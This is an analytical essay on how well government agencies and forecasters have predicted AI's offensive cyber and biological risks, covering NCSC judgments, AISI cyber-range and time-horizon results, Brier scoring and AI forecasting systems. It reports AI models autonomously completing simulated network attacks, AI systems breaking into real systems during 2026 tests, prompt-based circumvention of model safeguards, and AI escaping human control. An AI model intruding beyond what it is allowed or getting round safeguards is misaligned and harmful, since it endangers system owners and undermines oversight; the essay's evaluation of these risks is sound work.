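The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has models attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in six of ten attempts. The same version completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in three of ten attempts. The networks had no active defenders, and the models started with some access to them.

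On 1 December 2026, four weeks after the latest assessment, the NCSC responded to a more impressive result. Two models had solved the institute's hardest range, in which the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency's own post has a stronger title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The result does not contradict the November judgment that attackers will mainly speed up existing techniques, because a model's ability in a test does not show how criminals and spies will choose to use it. But it does suggest that a projection to 2028 can need review within a month.

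| Case | Did AI act without people? | Did it cover the whole attack? | Was it advanced? | Was it a real attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Mostly; people made key decisions | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Break-ins during tests, 2026 | Largely | In some cases | Mostly not | Real systems, but no hostile attacker |
| The institute's two earlier ranges | Yes | No; it started inside the network | Many steps, but no defenders | No |

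No case in the table meets every condition of the 2025 judgment, though each condition has at least an arguable example. Whether the judgment still stands therefore depends on how strictly one reads "fully", "end-to-end" and "advanced".

### An attempt at a score

Only a few of the judgments in the two earlier texts are specific enough to be proved wrong and can be publicly checked in some way. Four of them follow, with Brier scores calculated from the midpoint of each yardstick range. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

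| Judgment | Probability | Generous reading | Harsh reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: "more advanced uses" of AI arrive before 2025 | 30% | Did not happen: 0.09 | Did not happen: 0.09 |
| 2024: only actors with good data, expertise and resources make sophisticated use of AI | 85% | True until 2025 began: 0.02 | False by late 2025: 0.72 |
| 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks arrive "to 2027" | 30% | Have not happened: 0.09 | Have happened: 0.49 |
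| 2025: AI improves existing methods and does not create new kinds of attack | 85% | True so far: 0.02 | True so far: 0.02 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The same four judgments can make the agency look either excellent or worse than chance, but assessing each one separately narrows that range.

The judgment on advanced uses before 2025 was probably right, since it covered only eleven months and the largely automated intrusions that companies have reported came later. But the only explanation of "advanced" is one example, advanced malware generation, and a state that had done this in 2024 would not have announced it.

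The judgment about who could make sophisticated use of AI has held up worst. The NCSC thought attackers would need good training data of their own, expertise in both AI and hacking, and money. The spying campaign's backers presumably had money and skill, but they used a commercial model that somebody else had trained. The criminal whom Anthropic described in August 2025 did the same. Formally, both cases count against the judgment if "to 2025" means until the end of that year, but not if it means until the start. The first reading seems fairer, because the text as a whole covered "the next two years", which ran to January 2026.

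The judgment on full automation has held up so far. To call it wrong, one would have to count the accidental break-ins of 2026 as advanced attacks, and most of them were neither advanced nor intentional. However, "to 2027" could mean the end of this month or the end of next year, and the December test result makes the judgment look considerably riskier over the longer period.

The judgment about existing methods is holding up well. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen login details and social engineering. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account.

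With those verdicts, the four scores average 0.23, hardly better than always saying 50%, and one miss accounts for most of that. Four judgments are far too few to show whether the NCSC is well calibrated. The average also depends heavily on which judgments are included. Adding ten "almost certain" judgments that came true, each at about 97%, would lower it to 0.07, about the same as the Canadian analysts' score, even though the agency would be no better at judging AI.

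Many of those "almost certain" judgments could not be included in the table. In 2024 the agency was almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. Its annual reviews recorded 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024, 204 in the following year and 80 in the year to August 2026. The judgment compares attacks with those that would have happened without AI, which no one can count, so the fall does not refute it. The total also depends on defences, on who reports and on where the agency draws the line for "nationally significant". But an ordinary reader would take "increase the volume" to mean that there will be more attacks, and might think the fall proved the agency wrong.

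### Turning a judgment into a question

Much of the trouble comes from words that the NCSC could have pinned down when it wrote them. Its 2025 judgment on automation could become a resolvable question like this:

> Between 7 May 2025 and 31 December 2026, will an attacker use an AI system to break into an organisation's live network and steal data or disrupt a service, with the system receiving no human instructions after launch and exploiting at least one flaw that had no fix?

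The question also needs a rule for settling it. The answer is yes if the NCSC, its American counterpart CISA, or the AI's developer confirms such a case in a public report by 30 June 2027, and no otherwise.

Each clause replaces a vague term. The final date replaces "to 2027". "No person giving the system instructions after the launch" replaces "fully automated", and the sequence from break-in to theft or disruption replaces "end-to-end". The unfixed flaw replaces "advanced", which is crude because a skilful attack may use only old flaws, but anyone can check it. The word "deliberately" excludes accidents in testing, which should have a separate question. The extra six months allow for attacks that victims discover late.

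Under these rules, the 2025 spying campaign doesn't count because people made decisions along the way. The break-ins during tests don't count because nobody intended them, and the tests on the institute's ranges don't count because those were not live networks. Based on the public cases so far, the answer is no, so a forecast of 30% would score 0.09.

But a question this precise can mislead. An attack that is 90% automatic can do about as much damage as one that is wholly automatic, so the answer "no" might reassure a minister who has good reason to worry. The agency could ask several versions of the question, such as one that allows up to five human decisions after the launch (roughly the number in the spying campaign), one that allows at most one, and one that allows none. An analyst might then give probabilities of 70%, 45% and 30%. The probabilities cannot rise as the conditions get stricter,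 so managers can quickly check the reasoning, and a minister can see which step the analyst thinks is hard.

The question would also be scored using only public information. The NCSC could do better by keeping a private version and settling it with classified evidence.

The dates in the 2026 judgments need the same care. The review forecasts a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware on critical infrastructure "by 2028", which in ordinary English means before the start of 2028, fourteen months after publication. The NCSC's own headline gave two years. If "by 2028" includes the whole of 2028, the period is about 26 months. If the NCSC meant 85% over 26 months and the risk is the same every month, the chance over fourteen months is 1 − 0.15^(14/26), or about 64%. Reading "by 2028" as the shorter period would therefore lower the judgment by a whole band, to "likely" on the yardstick.

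Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a forecast in November that would be much easier to check. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes his prepared speech, which warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't on the yardstick, but the agency already publishes a yearly count of nationally significant incidents. It could fix the definition of such incidents in advance and publish now the probability, as a percentage, that it will record more than 204 of them between September 2026 and August 2027.

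### What readers were told

The agency's terms often changed before they reached the public. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reported that in June 2026 Horne called it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in critical infrastructure's old technology. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI, gave the same judgment as "likely". On the yardstick, "highly likely" means about 80–90% and "likely" means about 55–75%.

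The same thing happened in November. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that kept "highly likely" in its text, but the headline said Britain "must expect" an attack. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) gave the judgment as "likely" in its summary and as a certainty in its headline. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, also left out the likelihood, describing Britain as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

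Tech Monitor reported in 2025 that AI would "likely" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, although the NCSC had been almost certain of this. McFadden instead sounded more certain than the NCSC, telling the conference that AI "is going to" make attacks more frequent and intense.

Journalists have no reason to know that "likely" and "highly likely" are separate probability bands, and headlines have little room for the distinction. But anyone who later checks the NCSC's judgment will find it in circulation as 65%, 85% and 100%. Printing the range beside the term helped readers in tests by Wintle and colleagues, and it would probably help here too. Few reporters would shorten "highly likely (80–90%)" to "likely", and headlines would probably keep the number more often than they now keep "highly".

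### Measured trends at the AI Security Institute

The AISI works on a narrower question than the NCSC and gives its answers in numbers. It keeps a set of hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, in self-contained test setups, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's, for example, was 16 minutes.

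The institute fits an exponential curve through the best models over time. If d is the number of months in which the horizon doubles, then after m months:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(m/d)

In November 2025 it estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. The table shows what the two estimates imply for a model that starts at 16 minutes.

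| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 1 hour 34 minutes | 9 hours 11 minutes |

After two years, a model could do a morning of an expert's work on the slower curve and more than a full working day of it on the faster one. The institute changed its estimate by that much in three months.

It describes the curve as neither a prediction nor a law, but anyone who had used it as a forecast would have found it too slow within months, and then again later. By contrast, after a year and a half there is still no agreement on whether the NCSC's "unlikely" was right. A government that must plan around an estimate benefits when errors in that estimate show up quickly.

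The numbers are less reliable than they look. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. The two newest models succeeded at nearly all of these six, so the test could no longer measure the limit of their abilities. The institute also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. On its ranges, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

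The trend seems fairly robust for the period before the newest models. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering tasks, imply a doubling every 4.2 months over the same period. It remains unclear whether the two newest models began a faster trend or were a single jump.

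Even a perfect trend in models' measured abilities would not tell the NCSC how many attacks there will be or how much harm they will do. Those also depend on who has access to the models, what those people want, and how well the targets defend themselves. The institute says its results do not show how these abilities translate to defended systems in the real world. Extrapolating directly from the tests to the number of serious attacks would have worked badly so far, since models' measured abilities grew severalfold in the year to August 2026, while the NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents fell by more than half.

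The two bodies could therefore check each other. The institute's dated, numerical trend gives the NCSC a reason to revise a judgment such as "unlikely to 2027", and the NCSC's incident data could show whether rising AI ability is affecting victims. The institute says it works with the NCSC, which then advises businesses, but neither has published a forecast that uses the measured trend to estimate the probability of an attack.

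### Warnings from other agencies

The NCSC still publishes more scorable judgments about AI than its counterparts. In June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance, which links the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months, not years. Martin notes that by late September software makers had issued security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This does not make the warning wrong, because "could" is consistent with any outcome and the rush to fix flaws may partly explain why no comparable rise was seen.

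The American agencies also give Congress an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment, most recently in March 2026. It covers AI alongside wars, terrorism and drug trafficking. The agencies state their judgments in words, without percentages, and don't review how accurate earlier editions were. The 2025 edition shows why an outsider would struggle to do that review. In it, the agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to overtake the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They gave no probability that the strategy would succeed, so China's position in 2030 won't show whether they were right.

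MI5, Britain's domestic security service, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in October 2026. The centre is only weeks old and has no public record of probabilities or scores. MI5 already hosts the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sets the national terrorism threat level, the most familiar example of likelihood language in British public life. "Substantial" means that an attack is likely and "severe" that one is highly likely. Only the definition of the top level, "critical", mentions timing, and it refers to the near future. The level can therefore stay at "substantial" for years without anyone being able to say that it was wrong. If the new centre adopts the same format for AI, its warnings will be even harder to score than the NCSC's, which at least specify a year.

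## How forecasts about AI have fared

Private research groups have a longer public record of AI forecasts than any government, because they ask for percentages and dates and then publish the outcomes. Their record helps show whether people who forecast elections and border clashes well can also forecast AI, which the geopolitical tournaments left open.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which has worked closely with Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had proved their accuracy on short-term questions, mostly geopolitical, and experts who worked on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. The institute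 took them through four stages and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion.

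Either group could have been wrong. People who already worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, which could push the experts' figures up. The superforecasters may have known too little about AI to see what was coming. Tetlock had faced the same difficulty in the 1980s, when respected cold war analysts disagreed so deeply that he wondered what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then scored their forecasts, and by 2025 enough of the tournament's questions had closed to score both groups in the same way.

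### What the first answers showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Four were about AI, and AI did better on all four than either group had thought likely. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
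| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were simple yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. But the same burst of AI progress led to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate errors.

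Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI did not carry over to subjects such as climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters and experts had forecast 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid change as much as knowledge of AI, though two fields are too few to be sure.

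Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. As in the geopolitical tournaments, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The median did slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

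Accuracy on the short-term questions had close to zero correlation with views on long-term risk, so the scores do not settle the argument about extinction. The next large group of questions closes in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Forecasts of biological risk

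In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute applied the same methods to a threat governments take seriously, the risk that AI will help someone start an epidemic. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and then how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities.

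| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from using prompts to get around a model's restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought that together these would remove most of the added risk.

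Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The error matters because the low risk estimate of 0.3% depended on that timing. For example, an expert might have given AI a 10% chance of passing the test in time, and put the risk at 1.5% if it passed and 0.17% if it didn't, which averages out at 0.3%. Once AI has passed, the same answers imply a risk of 1.5%, five times the figure a minister would probably have read first.

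An expert could reasonably dispute that conclusion, because a model passing a test years earlier than forecast may mean that the test was a poorer guide to danger than it seemed. A later experiment gives this objection some support.

The non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work using either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from the summer of 2025. They had eight weeks and minimal instructions. Three core tasks, including growing human cells and producing a harmless type of virus, resembled steps in reconstructing a dangerous virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast the results.

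| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much of AI, and superforecasters came closest. Only about nine people finished all three tasks, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit, and the models were much weaker than today's. Still, experts in the same field underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test of laboratory skill and overestimated how much it would help a novice do the lab work. An assessment office needs forecasts of both, since a model that scores well on tests is a threat only if it helps someone do something harmful.

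After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of epidemic risk in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked what they would think if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. These answers are valuable because people committed in advance to how much a given result should change their minds, which the two sides in the 2022 tournament never did through argument.

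### The expert panel

AI changes so fast that a single survey soon goes out of date, so the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. The panel sends monthly questions to computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that policymakers routinely consult experts, yet researchers had done little to map the full range of expert and public views systematically. Many panelists answer the same question again later, which also shows how quickly they change their minds.

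The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth survey round, from April and May 2026. Participants rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

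On several questions, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. They expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028, while experts said 2030. If AGI comes this century, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. The comparison with 2022 is loose because the panel has different members, and its experts include economists as well as specialists in AI risk. But it suggests that superforecasters will change their forecasts substantially when events contradict them, even if arguments do not persuade them.

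The forecasters had still not raised their estimates enough. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. AI had already made most of the progress that the panel expected by the end of the year.

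### Eighteen months of forecasts scored

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts about AI, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but were still too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When a company head said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to eighteen.

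| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
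| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about the two tests than most of the panel, so typical forecasts were further out than the table shows. The worst forecast is the one for mathematics, where the median date from more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences was 28 years too late.

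Todd is not a neutral scorer, because in March 2025 he argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he reports his own failures as plainly as other people's, including a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027, and anyone can check the figures. He compares median forecasts with outcomes, which shows the direction of the errors but not whether the forecasters' probabilities were well calibrated. Most of his examples are test scores and revenue, where growth has been fastest. The forecasters did well on slower subjects. Most of them correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

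People who expected very rapid progress have a mixed record too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of its pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the latest speed-up from AI's own contribution to research was "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI would surpass teams of the best human researchers before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027.

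### Why the forecasts were too slow

Starting from the base rate is the habit that helps most in geopolitical forecasting, but for AI the base rate can reflect conditions that no longer hold. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven mathematical problems, listed in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each. Mathematicians solved one in the following 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. The forecasters may have reached 5% another way, but anyone who started from the historical record would have arrived at a similar number. That record contains only human attempts, so it could not show what would happen once AI began working on the problems.

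Metaculus, a website where people and machines forecast on public questions, gives its own AI forecasters standard instructions to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time." This is good advice about most governments and borders, and the success of the no-change rule on the 2022 questions supports it, but it doesn't suit AI test scores.

A better starting point would be the rate at which AI itself has been improving, and forecasters seem to have given that too little weight. The panel's April survey started from 1.5 hours, with about 8.4 months of the year left. Extending the trend in METR's results, a doubling every 4.2 months, gives:

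1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/4.2) = 6 hours

Todd forecast 6 hours. The panel's median of about 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, which would have meant a sharp slowdown. Todd also admits to misreading the test scores at first. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that has just reached 4% may be only a few doublings from passing 50%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will expect the next gain to be only two points.

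Forecasters also have very little history to learn from. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster for only a few months, and nobody could look up how such bursts usually end. Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last and often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new. That was a sensible hedge, but it was wrong on several questions at once. If a forecaster gives a 15% chance that AI will speed up and it does, ten questions about AI will all come out on the fast side, and the forecaster will look badly wrong on every one, even if 15% was reasonable.

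Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. People who keep erring in the same direction have a reason to adjust, just as an agency would if its records showed that its analysts were underconfident. Some of the experts Alexander mentions deny that AI forecasts have a problem at all, but that is harder to believe now than it was after one surprise.

Trends cannot safely replace judgment on every question about AI, however. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture. Its technical forecasts succeeded by extending straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but no such line exists for the decisions of governments or criminal groups. The evidence so far suggests that an office should estimate AI's abilities from measured trends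 and rely on forecasters with a good geopolitical record to judge people's intentions.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI has meanwhile become good at ordinary forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical system as a leading model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. One of the best systems, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

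The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how AI systems caught up with superforecasters on that benchmark, where the human forecasts date from 2024. The systems first matched superforecasters on questions generated from data series such as share prices, where looking up many past values helps. By July 2026, Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a system anchored to market prices will follow the market when it overreacts to news, which superforecasters did not do on one question about the US Federal Reserve. This objection is sound for any system that can see the market price.

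Contests that put people and machines on the same questions at the same time avoid comparing AI with old human scores. In one such contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems took the first two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville, who works with one of the forecasting start-ups, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people, but now thinks it is close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

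Rankings in an open contest are a rough guide to skill, because they depend heavily on how many questions each entrant answers. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of the website's own simple AI forecasters came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

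The closest thing to a fair test is the regular match between ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus and the ten best AI entrants. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question in each season. A negative score means the professionals were ahead, and zero means the teams were level.

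| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. People still have a slight lead for someone who needs the best single forecaster. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

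AI forecasters have two weaknesses that matter for threat assessment. The first is with conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested it about a year ago. The researchers he spoke to think AI has improved but is still behind the top superforecasters. Many of ministers' questions are conditional, such as whether a new safeguard would reduce a risk. The second weakness is that AI systems have shared the human blind spot about AI, as the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem shows.

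### What an assessment office could do with them

The main attraction of AI forecasting is that it saves money and time. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters needs thousands of dollars and several weeks for one problem, whereas an AI system can answer the same question every morning. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes an arrangement that an office could copy almost unchanged. Metaculus runs the leading models with fixed instructions on most of its open questions and scores them as the outcomes become known.

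Machine forecasts would be most useful to an intelligence agency as the baseline that the Canadian forecasts lacked. If an office records a model's probability for each resolvable judgment on the day an analyst finishes a report, it can later compare the model's accuracy with the analyst's. When the model has only public information, the difference in Brier scores also shows roughly how much the analysts' expertise and secret sources add together. The office has to query the model that day, because a later answer may draw on information about the outcome.

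The NCSC, for example, could turn its judgment on fully automated attacks into precise questions, some that count attacks with a few human decisions and one that counts only attacks with none, and put them to several AI systems each week. It would learn which systems gave inconsistent answers without waiting until 2027. If the forecasts from all the systems suddenly jumped, the NCSC would have reason to revisit its written judgment before the next scheduled revision.

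Based on the results so far, the office should withhold market prices from the AI systems, or it may be paying for forecasts that just copy them. It should combine only a handful of systems with good records, because in the summer match a team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.1, while the ten best scored −0.3. On questions about AI's own abilities, it should record a simple extrapolation of the measured trend alongside the AI forecasts, because both people and AI systems have underestimated the pace of progress. It could then compare their scores to see which to trust, at least on questions that close within a year or two.

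## Rare and unprecedented events: what scoring can and cannot check

Governments also want judgments about events that have never happened. In 2022 the US Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. The resulting RAND report (2024) covers AI, asteroid impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Nobody can score a thirty-year forecast until the thirty years have passed, and small probabilities are hard to check even when the outcomes are known quickly.

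### How many questions a check needs

Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 1% of the time. One forecaster gives every such event 1%, and a rival gives every one 5%. When an event doesn't happen, the rival's Brier score is worse by 0.05² − 0.01² = 0.0024. When an event does happen, the rival's score is better by 0.99² − 0.95² = 0.0776. Since 99 questions in 100 end without the event, the rival's average disadvantage is:

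0.99 × 0.0024 − 0.01 × 0.0776 = 0.0016

This is 0.04², the square of the rival's four-point error. In general, if the true rate is p and the rival's forecast is off by d, the rival scores worse by d² on average.

Luck can easily hide such a small gap. On any one question the rival's disadvantage takes one of two values, which lie 2d apart (0.08 in the example). Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2d√(p(1 − p)), or about 0.008 here, five times the gap itself. Averaging over N independent questions divides that spread by √N, and the result is the standard error. Statisticians commonly want a gap of at least two standard errors before they rule out luck:

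d² = 2 × 2d√(p(1 − p)) / √N

Solving for N gives the number of questions needed:

N = 16p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 1% and d = 4 points, N is 16 × 0.0099 / 0.0016 = 99, or about a hundred questions.

A simple count gives the same answer. The forecast closer to the observed frequency gets the better Brier score, so over a hundred questions the 5% forecaster beats the 1% forecaster only if more than three events happen. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of that is about 2%. If the true rate is 5%, the number of events varies more, so it takes about 475 questions to show that the 1% forecaster is wrong.

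| True rate | Rival forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 84 |
| 1% | 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,584 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 197 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,975 |

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends stating the likelihood of unprecedented AI harms in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact figures. The table supports this recommendation, because telling 1% from 10% takes far fewer questions than telling 1% from 2%. But each tenfold drop in probability multiplies the number of questions needed by ten.

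An agency that forecasts coups in 200 countries could collect a hundred suitable questions in a year, though a regional crisis would make some of the answers depend on one another. It has no such questions about AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. Settling this dispute by Brier score would require outcomes from about 90 separate worlds if the superforecasters are right, and about 680 if the experts are.

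In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One always states it, while the other never says less than 1%. They calculate that the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of ranking the first one ahead. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in how one set turns out does not cancel luck in the other. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel and about 80,000 questions would be enough. Only about 800 of those would concern events rarer than 1%, but even that is more than the roughly 500 questions of all kinds that the Good Judgment Project asked in four years.

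Their objection about transfer is harder to answer. Even someone with a proven record on rare coups and epidemics may be a poor judge of AI catastrophe, because no set of similar past events connects the two. By contrast, astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen, because physics relates an impact's energy to how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system might escape human control.

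### Belief and plausibility

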